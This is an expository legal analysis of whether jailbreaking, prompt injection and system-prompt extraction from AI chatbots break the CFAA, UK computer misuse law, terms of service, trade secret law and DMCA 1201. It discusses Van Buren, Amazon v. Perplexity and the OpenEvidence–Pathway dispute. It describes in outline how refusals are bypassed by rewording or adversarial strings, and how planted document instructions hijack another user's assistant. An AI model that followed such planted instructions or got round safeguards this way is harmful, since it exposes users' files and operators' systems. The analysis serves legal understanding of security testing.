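Developers also pay people to defeat guardrails. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one developer's May 2025 offer of up to $25,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that could elicit dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different questions. The offer was open for about a week. OpenAI has run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's public safety programme also covers flaws that let people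 bypass abuse protections, if material harm could result. These companies evidently consider some guardrail failures flaws worth fixing.

But a reward shows only that a failure matters to the company. Under Google's older rules on product abuse, two kinds of problem can earn a reward. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and requires protection against exploitation at scale. Most jailbreaks resemble abuse risks, because attackers exploit the model's ability to answer freely worded questions, which is also what makes it useful.

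A refusal also differs from a password check. A designer can calculate the chance that someone will guess a randomly generated password, reduce it by making the password longer, and lock the account after five wrong guesses, but nobody can calculate the chance that an untried wording will get past a refusal. A password check also helps establish who is making the request. Most guardrails apply the same rule to everyone, so they are badly suited to information that some users may have and others may not. A payroll clerk needs the salary file that Ana must not see, and a refusal strict enough to stop Ana however she words her request would stop the clerk too.

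Some guardrails include an access control. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on every request to block dangerous biology and turns it off only for vetted researchers. The code that checks the account to decide whether the block applies is an access control, and the same kind of check could protect a salary file, which the classifier could not. Someone who steals a researcher's login to get the unblocked service bypasses that control, while someone who rewords a question until the classifier misses it evades only a content filter. Both may get the same dangerous text, and the developer has good reason to treat both attacks as serious, whether or not the law counts the filter as a barrier.

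## When prompting becomes unauthorised access in law

The main US law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. No court has yet decided whether a customer violates the Act if she steals no password but rewords a request until a model complies. Lawyers have to reason from cases about police records, social networks and online shopping, where the disputed barrier was usually a login page, a letter or a contract term.

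### The elements of the offence

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and gets information from a protected computer as a result. A prosecutor has to prove five elements.

1. The defendant acted intentionally.
2. She accessed a computer.
3. She had no authorization to access it, or she had some authorization and exceeded it.
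4. She obtained information by doing so.
5. The computer was a protected one.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that courts treat practically any internet-connected computer as protected. A hosted model therefore qualifies. According to the paper, courts take "intentionally" to refer to a person's conscious objective, and a good motive is no defence. A tester who breaks in to help the developer can therefore still satisfy the intent element.

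The third element has two branches, and permitted information matters differently in each. "Without authorization" concerns entry to the computer. Someone who breaks into a server and reads only a public statute has still entered without authorization and obtained information. Under the Act, "exceeds authorized access" covers people who may use the computer but obtain information in it that they are "not entitled so to obtain". Ana has a valid account, so her case would normally fall under the second branch.

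Companies can also sue under the Act if they show one of several kinds of harm, most often a loss of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court indicated that such losses must come from technological harm. The cost of repairing a server would qualify more easily than embarrassment over a system prompt posted on social media.

### Van Buren's gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding his authorized access, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

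Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government argued that it referred to the circumstances, which meant that an officer entitled to a record for police work was not entitled to it for a bribe. The majority held that it referred to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that the person may access. In the Court's example, an employee who may open Folder Y does not violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but she does if she obtains information from Folder X, which is closed to her.

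The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot access a given computer or a given area within it. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the Court's worry that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technological or may also come from a contract or policy. *Van Buren* settles that a limit on purpose is not a gate, but a written rule that puts certain files off limits for every purpose might still be one. If Ana's firm had such a rule for salary files but forgot to set any permissions, a court that accepted only technological gates would find no closed gate, while one that accepted contractual gates might find that she had entered Folder X. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit leaned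 towards the technological view in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, holding that current employees do not violate the Act by breaking workplace computer policies when there is no evidence of code-based hacking.

A refusal is hard to place in either category because it comes from software but doesn't depend on who is asking, and it may or may not repeat a rule from a contract.

### Public pages, revoked permission and forbidden methods

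In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a data company copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a preliminary injunction in 2022. It found serious questions about whether the Act could apply, because a public page has no access restrictions. LinkedIn later obtained a judgment for breach of contract. The court's reasoning would help someone who extracts text from a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in, but it would help Ana less because she must log in.

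*United States v. Auernheimer* concerned data that a server sent to anyone who made a correctly formatted request. In 2010, AT&T's website filled in an iPad owner's email address whenever it received the serial number of the owner's SIM card. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed serial numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Andrew Auernheimer helped publicise the leak. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The judges said in a footnote that they had seen no evidence that the program breached a password gate or other code-based barrier. However, they were discussing New Jersey's computer crime law and said they did not need to resolve the point, so the case gives testers less legal support than its fame suggests.

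Permission can also end. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had allowed Power, a rival service, to act through their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power lacked authorization after the letter because it needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. The court also said that violating a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to establish liability. In *hiQ*, the court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had put its data behind a login.

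A refusal to answer one question leaves Ana's account open and gives her no information about her right to use the service, so it is not much like Facebook's letter. A notice that her account is banned is much closer. *Power Ventures* suggests that if she then opened another account under a false name, she might be accessing the service without authorization, even if she asked only for a public statute.

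The case most like Ana's reworded request for her own contract is *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), which the Ninth Circuit decided under California and Nevada law. Rimini maintained Oracle software for Oracle's licensed customers and downloaded support files with automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited. Wu explains that the court looked at whether Rimini was authorized to take the files at all. It generally was, so downloading them by a forbidden method did not violate California's computer crime statute. The decision isn't binding on the federal Act, but its reasoning fits *Van Buren's* two folders well.

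### The case that prompt injection is a crime

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that at least some prompt injection is already illegal under section 1030(a)(2). His argument can be set out in five premises.

1. Under *Van Buren*, a person lacks authorization when code prevents her from reaching part of a system and she gets around it.
2. Generative AI systems contain code that separates permitted content from forbidden content.
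3. Prompt injection bypasses that code.
4. The output is information obtained from a protected computer, whether the system had stored it or generated it on the spot.
5. People who engineer such prompts do so intentionally.

The 2024 article calls this access without authorization. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) classifies the offence as access in excess of authorization, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI beyond what its developers authorized. The second description better fits a customer with a valid account.

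Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Kilovaty describes the restrictions as hard-coded. In his example, a model refuses to write a social media post that encourages drunk driving, then writes one after researchers add a string of letters and symbols to the request. But chat models generally learn such refusals in training, not from code that lists forbidden posts. His description fits a separate output filter better. He would presumably reply that a trained model is software too, since he believes the Act and its case law make little distinction between types of protective code.

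The fourth premise is stronger for extraction than for his own examples, because the definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer". A memorised chapter is already in the weights and a system prompt is already in the context, whereas the post about drunk driving did not exist until the model composed it.

Evidence that the user chose her words carefully isn't enough to establish the fifth premise. An odd string of symbols shows that she wanted to change the model's behaviour, but not that she wanted something she wasn't entitled to have. Someone trying to get her own contract from an assistant that keeps refusing might write equally odd prompts.

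Kilovaty supports the argument by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, which Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, considers "unauthorized and illegal". If Kerr is right, Kilovaty reasons, prompt injection should be treated the same way, because both attacks make a system perform an action that code would normally restrict. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, quotes one of Kerr's reasons, that SQL injection is contrary to the software's intended function.

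That reason does not carry over easily to chatbots. A surname box is meant to take a surname, not to run commands, but a chatbot accepts any request in ordinary language and is built to follow instructions. The comparison with SQL injection works best when the model is connected to a real database. If a user's wording makes an assistant fetch another customer's records, the user has obtained much the same thing as an SQL attacker, by much the same method. The comparison works badly when the wording only makes a model recite a song.

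Kilovaty himself raises another difficulty. For Kerr, bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". A password requirement is the standard example of a real barrier. The refusals that Ahmed and colleagues got past by rewording their prompts in the book experiments look more like speed bumps, although stronger safeguards might not.

Kilovaty concedes that the distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. He suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorization, based more on the user's state of mind and on what the model generated. He would reserve prosecution for a limited set of dangerous outputs, such as malicious code. But the present Act doesn't grade information by danger. One ground for treating the offence as a felony is that the information is worth more than $5,000, so obtaining a customer list could be a more serious offence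 than obtaining a recipe for explosives. His proposal may be sensible policy, but it is evidence that the existing elements of the offence don't identify the conduct that worries him.

### The areas of a language model

Albert and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the 2020 study of legal risks in machine learning research, are more hesitant. They think a reasonable case can be made for liability, even for testing in good faith. They consider it clear that someone with no right to use the model at all, such as a person who bypassed its login, would be liable, but find liability "far less clear" for a user who already has access.

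Albert and colleagues' doubt comes from *Van Buren*'s reference to "areas" of a computer, by which the Court had in mind files, folders and databases. A language model has an input box, a system prompt and a set of weights, and a court would have to decide whether these are separate areas. Albert and colleagues find support in the opinion for two readings.

Some passages suggest that a person exceeds her access by entering a closed area. On this reading, a user who types into a prompt box she is allowed to use has not entered a closed area, even if the model returns private training text. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret, which may be wrong but is not breaking in.

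Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are off limits, with no suggestion that the person must enter them. On that reading, a user could be liable for information returned through a prompt box they were allowed to use. Liability would depend on what puts an area off limits, which could be anything from an authentication requirement to a simple safety filter.

The comparison to a thief at the door, though appealing, would also excuse an SQL injection attacker, who only types into a box he may use and waits for the answer. Hardly anyone thinks he escapes the Act for that reason, so a court would probably not require entry in such a literal sense. The second reading is too broad. If a model's earlier instructions are enough to put information off limits, an operator could create a federal crime by adding a sentence to a system prompt that the user has never seen.

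A court could avoid both results by looking for areas that the system keeps separate for different users. The software around a model has many, such as tenants, accounts and document permissions. The weights have none, because no part of them is set aside for a particular customer. The system prompt enters the same context as the user's question. Under this approach, defeating an access control could be a crime, and most rewording of prompts would be left to other areas of law. It is a plausible development of *Van Buren*, but no court has adopted it for language models.

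Albert and colleagues doubt that the other parts of section 1030, which deal with damage, cover an injection that only retrieves information, because courts generally distinguish damage from a loss of confidentiality. One provision could still apply if an attacker without any authorisation caused the developer to spend money responding to the attack. Albert and colleagues also consider a First Amendment defence, since prompts in ordinary English may be protected speech.

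Companies have already described prompting as hacking. Albert and colleagues cite a filing in which OpenAI claimed that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, so the court did not have to decide whether the prompting was hacking. The medical AI company OpenEvidence has gone further and sued a competitor over the alleged extraction of its system prompt.

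### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals decision on AI agents under the Act concerns the second element, access. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes how the Assistant shops on Amazon. When a user tells it to find a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser runs on the user's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

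Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Act and its California equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge, relying on *Power Ventures*, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order about a week later, as Bloomberg reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A three-judge panel vacated the order on 4 August.

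The panel found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Its central reasoning was that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel also reasoned that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, because it did not communicate with those servers directly. In the panel's view, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

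The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for conspiracy or aiding and abetting. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel observed that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed authorisation.

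The decision is narrow. The panel said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. It left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing a website. According to Wu, it also declined to rule on the remaining elements, so it did not decide whether Amazon's objections and technical blocks had removed anyone's authorization. In a footnote, it noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

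The panel's ruling still stood in December 2026. Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to take the case (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. Eslinger reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), that the judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Because the panel relied heavily on how the desktop browser communicates, a product with a different design could lead to a different result.

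The ruling matters for extraction mainly because it suggests that a court may treat the person directing an assistant as the one gaining access. If Ana tells her assistant to open a file, she may be the one who accesses it, and the assistant's wider rights would not necessarily become hers. The ruling is an imperfect analogy for Ana's case because her assistant runs on the operator's servers, and the panel reserved judgment on agents under a provider's control.

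Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, because many agents now run on their providers' own machines. He would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has that user's authorization, unless the provider uses the session for its own purposes. He also argues that Amazon's technical block was not a real gate, because the customers' logins remained valid and Amazon objected only to their choice of tool. If using a forbidden browser does not make a permitted visit unlawful, it would be odd for the wording of a prompt to do so. But this is Wu's position, not the court's, and a judge who shares Kilovaty's view of code-based restrictions could well disagree about the block.

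### Injected text in someone else's assistant

It is hardest to determine who gains access when a stranger plants instructions in a document and another person's assistant follows them. Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell, argues that the Act does not cover such an attack. The attacker writes only in his own document or web page, and the assistant opens the victim's files with her valid credentials. Both are authorised to access what they access, and the software has no criminal intent. Khanna therefore wants Congress to amend the definition of exceeding authorized access.

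Albert and colleagues see a similar obstacle, because a tricked user triggers the access unintentionally, which would limit liability.

The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because people can commit crimes through instruments. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the best-known early conviction under the Act. Robert Morris's self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. He did not direct each intrusion, but the court still treated the access as his.

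*Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't help the attacker either. The panel attributed the access to shoppers because the Assistant was carrying out their instructions, but a victim of prompt injection gave no instruction to send her files to a stranger. If courts adopted Wu's idea of asking whom the agent was acting for, the answer would often be the attacker, although Wu developed the idea for providers, not for injection. California's statute may be easier to apply because it also covers a person who causes the access. No court has decided the question under either law.

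### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally and without authorization. This priority specifically includes people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

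The order changes priorities but leaves the elements of the offence the same. Its wording presupposes that the access was illegal, so it doesn't help decide whether a reworded prompt counts as illegal access. It also seems to have been drafted for cases where somebody uses AI to break into another computer, whereas an extraction attack targets the AI system itself. The two overlap when a tester uses an assistant to reach files elsewhere, and a prosecutor could then cite the order as a reason to take an interest. The Justice Department has a separate policy against charging good-faith security research, but Albert and colleagues point out that a department can change its policy at any time.

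### The UK offence

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits extraction more closely in some ways. A person commits the offence if she causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. She doesn't have to succeed. Displaying data on a screen counts as securing access to it, so a court would have less need to decide whether a prompt "enters" an area of a model. Access is unauthorised if she is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks consent from someone who is. In a 1999 extradition case, *Allison*, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customer accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. Ana's deliberate search for a colleague's salary would therefore be risky in Britain even without a technical gate, if she knew she lacked consent. An innocent question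 that returned the same file would not meet the knowledge requirement. How the offence applies to memorised text or a system prompt is also untested.

### Ana's items under the US Act

The likely results depend on how Ana obtains each item, so some items appear more than once.

| Item and route | Likely result | Closest authority | Has a court decided it for a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statute, after she rewords a refused request | No offence | *Van Buren*, *hiQ* | No |
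| Her own contract, after she rewords a refused request | No offence | *Van Buren*, *Rimini* | No |
| The operator's instructions, by rewording | Uncertain | The two readings of *Van Buren* | No |
| A colleague's salary, which the model volunteers | No offence | The requirement of intent | No |
| A colleague's salary, which she deliberately has the assistant fetch | Arguably an offence | *Van Buren's* closed folder | No |
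| Another customer's contract, through a stolen login | Offence | The text of the Act | No, but the rule for ordinary computers is clear |
| A copy of the model, built from answers to her own questions | Doubtful | None | No |

The operator's instructions are the best test case for the debate between Kilovaty and Albert and colleagues. Ana has a valid account, and the instructions are in the computer, but the operator would prefer her not to see them. If she gets past the model's refusal with a prompt, she exceeds her access if that refusal counts as a gate, but not if only a check on her account can be one. The rule of lenity favours the second reading, because people can hardly have fair notice of a crime when its boundary depends on how they word a prompt.

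The deliberate search for the salary file carries more legal risk for her, even if the model never refuses. Her employer has closed the payroll server to her account, and she knows it. A prosecutor would compare the server to Folder X and argue that she used the assistant to get around the restriction. Her lawyer would reply that the firm left the search index open to every employee, and would cite the footnote in *Auernheimer* about information that a company publishes by mistake. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument if the firm can prove she knew the server was closed to her. Without that proof, her access looks like the result of her employer's configuration error.

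Extracting a model's weights is furthest from anything the courts have considered. Breaking into the developer's servers to download them is plainly unauthorised access. But if someone trains a copy on answers that her account allowed her to request, she was permitted to obtain each answer. The developer objects to what she did with the answers afterwards, and under *Van Buren* a restriction on the purpose of access is a weak basis for a charge of unauthorised access.

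## Contracts, trade secrets and anti-circumvention law

A customer who extracts information from a chatbot without committing a computer crime can still lose a lawsuit. The company behind the chatbot may sue her for breaking the contract she accepted at sign-up or for taking a trade secret. In the United States, it may also claim that she bypassed a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Being allowed to have the information protects her less reliably against these claims than it does under the anti-hacking statute, because a contract can forbid a method of extraction regardless of what information it produces.

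### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict extraction, but in different words. The table covers OpenAI's terms of December 2024, Anthropic's consumer terms and usage policy of 2025, and Google's general terms of May 2024. The companies revise these documents often, so a tester should check the version in force at the time of testing.

| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
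|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned, including attempts to discover the components of its models | Banned | Banned where the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information |
| Getting around safeguards | Banned for any protective measure or safety mitigation | Banned where the aim is harmful output, unless Anthropic has approved it | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection banned outside Google's own testing programmes |
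| Automated collection | Programmatic extraction of data or output banned | Scraping banned, as is most automated access without an API key | Automated access banned where a page's machine-readable instructions exclude it |
| Training on the answers | Banned for models that compete with OpenAI | Banned without permission | Banned for machine learning models generally |

All three make an exception where the law protects a user's right to reverse engineer.

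Ana uses a product that another company built on a developer's model. That company accepted the developer's terms, and Ana or her employer accepted the company's, which may be stricter or looser. If she had instead signed up directly with Google, Anthropic or OpenAI and reworded her request until the model printed her own employment contract, Google's ban on adversarial prompting, read literally, could cover what she did. Anthropic's rule on safeguards would not, because the output was not harmful. Under OpenAI's terms, the answer would depend on whether a mistaken refusal counts as a protective measure.

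Providers usually respond to a breach by closing the account, which doesn't require a court order. They can also sue for an injunction and compensation, but compensation generally depends on how much the provider lost. That loss is almost nothing when a customer extracts a public statute, but it may be large when a competitor extracts training material for a rival product. OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes with US consumers, so few of those disputes would produce a public ruling.

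Contract claims can succeed even when anti-hacking claims are weak. The Ninth Circuit doubted that hiQ's copying of public LinkedIn profiles was unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

### OpenEvidence's case against Pathway

The best-documented dispute over a system prompt began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence sued a Montreal competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie. OpenEvidence is a Massachusetts company whose chatbot uses medical research to answer clinicians' questions. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) makes one allegation about credentials and another about prompting.

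Members of the public could ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week, using a model trained on a smaller dataset. Healthcare providers who registered with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number issued by a US government agency, could ask unlimited questions using the company's strongest model. According to the complaint, Mullie registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a real medical professional in Florida.

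The complaint alleges that six weeks later, on 9 November, Mullie sent dozens of requests for the system prompt, many of them disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence's lawyers demanded in December that Pathway stop, and OpenEvidence says that Pathway tried to gain access again afterwards.

The complaint quotes Mullie's requests but none of the chatbot's replies. It alleges that Pathway obtained some or all of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff suspects this but can't yet show it.

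Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot repeatedly replied that the question was outside its scope. Mullie is a licensed physician in Canada, where doctors have no NPI, and he registered under his own name and email address. The memorandum doesn't address the allegation that the number he entered belonged to someone in Florida. Pathway also accuses OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering of posing as a physician to open a Pathway account, and admits that companies in this market often test each other's products.

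A judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. Pathway therefore had to answer five claims largely on the facts as OpenEvidence alleged them.

| Claim | OpenEvidence's case | Pathway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway took, or threatened to take, the system prompt by deception | The complaint neither describes the secret nor shows that anyone got it |
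| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A false identity and deceptive prompts gave Pathway access it had no right to | The site was public, no information came out and no system suffered damage |
| Breach of contract | The terms ban impersonation and attempts to circumvent protective measures | The terms are not an enforceable contract, and a failed attempt did no harm |
| Section 1201 of the copyright statute | Registration checks and built-in refusals protected copyrighted software | An ordinary login and a conversation circumvent nothing |
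| Unfair competition under Massachusetts law | Pathway targeted a Massachusetts company and its local customers | Pathway took nothing, and it acted from Canada |

### The login and the prompts, considered separately

OpenEvidence alleged that a competitor used someone else's National Provider Identifier (NPI) to gain access and asked for the system prompt. Either act can happen without the other. A competitor could use a borrowed NPI and ask only about drug doses, or an American doctor could register honestly and ask for the system prompt.

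The competitor lied to get a better service. This broke OpenEvidence's terms, which require users to give accurate information and not impersonate anyone. He may also have entered a closed part of the service. Pathway Medical argued that Mullie could have typed the same requests on the public version. That is only partly convincing, because the public version allowed two questions a week, so two dozen requests would have taken twelve weeks, and a different model would have answered them. The harm from his lie was probably small, though, because he obtained only medical information.

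The doctor did not lie and was entitled to use the service, so any claim against her would depend on how the law treats her prompts. The terms ban any "attempt to circumvent any protective technological measure", so she could be in breach even if the chatbot revealed nothing. A court would have to decide whether training a model to keep its instructions private counts as such a measure, and it might interpret an unclear term against the company that wrote it.

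The complaint links the two allegations by claiming that Pathway used its improper access to try to get the system prompt. But a valid NPI never entitled anyone to read that prompt. OpenEvidence withheld it from everyone, including real doctors, so the false number only gave Mullie more chances to ask for it.

Pathway's main defense to the contract claim was that the terms were a "browsewrap" agreement, which a website declares binding on visitors who never click to accept it. Massachusetts courts are reluctant to enforce such agreements. The argument would work well for an anonymous visitor, but Mullie had registered, and OpenEvidence said that he accepted the terms then. A court would have needed to know what the registration page showed him.

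Pathway's argument about harm was better. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 on investigating Pathway's accounts and blocking them. Pathway replied that the anti-hacking statute does not recognise the cost of blocking a competitor who has damaged nothing as a loss. It also argued that a conversation "that went nowhere" was not an injury under the contract. The unfair competition claim had a further weakness, because Massachusetts courts look at where the defendant acted rather than where the plaintiff felt the effects.

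### Trade secrets and improper means

Trade secret law offers a plaintiff more than contract law usually does. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) mentions injunctions and potentially large damages among the advantages, and reports that lawyers and professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting of OpenEvidence's claims.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, and disclosing or using a secret acquired that way.

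The Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage, electronic or otherwise. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful way of acquiring the information. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to discover how it was made. For example, a company may buy a rival's drink and analyse it in a laboratory, even if the recipe is secret.

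OpenEvidence used a similar example. It accepted that AI companies test one another's products and compared this to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. It argued that prompt injection was like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe, or impersonating a trusted colleague.

Asking an AI system for its system prompt is hard to classify as either reverse engineering or misrepresentation. The user examines only what the product gives her, like someone who tastes a soda to work out its recipe. But an AI system, unlike a drink, can be talked into disclosing its secrets, and deceiving an employee into disclosing them would be misrepresentation. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare successful prompt injection to a spy film in which a truth drug makes the victim give up state secrets. They point out that courts usually protect a product's hidden architecture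 much more than its visible features.

The comparison with a deceived employee assumes that software can be deceived in the legally relevant sense. A user who pretends to be an administrator at least makes a false statement, but it is hard to identify a misrepresentation when a user asks for the instructions and the model prints them. The false NPI would have helped OpenEvidence because it was a false statement to the company itself, but OpenEvidence would still have needed to show that the lie led to the acquisition of the secret.

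A way of obtaining a trade secret can be improper even if it is otherwise legal. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that two photographers used improper means when they flew over an unfinished chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. They had not trespassed or broken a contract with the company. The court thought it unreasonable to expect du Pont to put a roof over a construction site. OpenEvidence could have argued that it was equally unreasonable to expect a company to build a chatbot that resists every possible wording of a prompt.

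A contract term that bans reverse engineering doesn't necessarily make it an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim based on reverse engineering that a software licence had prohibited. Aqua Connect could still sue for breach of contract. The court applied California's trade secret statute, so a court elsewhere might rule differently.

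### Whether a recited prompt can be secret

Rutledge (2025) asks whether details that a language model freely provides can still be a trade secret. The answer depends largely on how freely the model provides them. If an assistant prints its instructions for anyone who asks, a competitor can readily ascertain them, and the operator will have trouble claiming that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. But the rest of the instructions may well remain secret if one user in a million gets a fragment after weeks of effort.

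OpenEvidence said that it encrypted code, let only a handful of employees see its prompt, and had staff sign confidentiality agreements. These precautions mostly prevent leaks from inside the company. It relied on terms of use, account bans and training the model to resist injection to protect the prompt from users at the chat window. A defendant could cite OWASP's advice that developers should not treat system prompts as secrets. The company could reply that the Act requires measures to be reasonable, not perfect, and that no developer knows how to make a model refuse every time.

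The outcome of that dispute would affect the whole industry. If model training alone can't satisfy the requirement, few system prompts are trade secrets, because the model must read the prompt to follow it. An operator could still protect valuable methods by keeping them in separate software that returns only results to the model.

The prompt's contents also matter, because an instruction to be polite is worth nothing to a competitor, while a long set of tested rules for weighing conflicting medical studies might be worth a lot. Pathway Medical complained that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a blueprint, a brain and a crown jewel without describing what was in it, even in a sealed filing that only the court and the parties could read. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts. This undercuts any suggestion that system prompts are inherently secret, although it doesn't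 make another company's prompt public.

*Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* quotes OpenEvidence's lead counsel, Stephen Broome, as saying that the law clearly protects underlying computer code. That is true, but plain English instructions can also be trade secrets if they are valuable and secret.

Pathway's best argument was that trying to acquire a secret is different from acquiring it. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* raises the question of whether a failed attempt to extract a secret is misappropriation. It seems not to be under the Act's civil definition, which requires a person to acquire, disclose or use the secret. But a court may issue an injunction against *threatened* misappropriation, which explains why OpenEvidence alleged "actual or threatened" acquisition throughout. A failed extraction could therefore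 lead to an injunction, though damages would be hard to justify because the secret never left the company. The criminal provisions on trade secret theft do cover attempts.

### Section 1201 and locks on copyrighted works

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The classic example is encryption on a film disc. A password easily meets the statute's definition of effective control, which is that, in ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

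A model's refusal fits the definition of an access control poorly. No password or key makes the model disclose its system prompt to an approved user, and people use the same text box whether they want the prompt or a recipe. An operator might answer that the definition of circumvention is broad, since it covers avoiding or bypassing a measure without the owner's authority, as well as descrambling and decrypting. Even so, there must first be a measure that controls access, and a tendency to decline isn't obviously one.

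The section attracts plaintiffs because they can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving loss. OpenEvidence asked for these damages and listed NPI checks, passwords, account blocks and its platform's built-in rejections as protective measures.

Pathway Medical cited decisions holding that entering a working username and password without permission, unlike bypassing the login, is not circumvention. OpenEvidence could have replied that it had not assigned the borrowed NPI to anyone and used it only to check a user's profession, although that would make the number look even less like an access control on software. Pathway also argued that the public version provided another way to access the software. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court refused to apply the anti-circumvention section to a measure that restricted one form of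 access but left another unrestricted.

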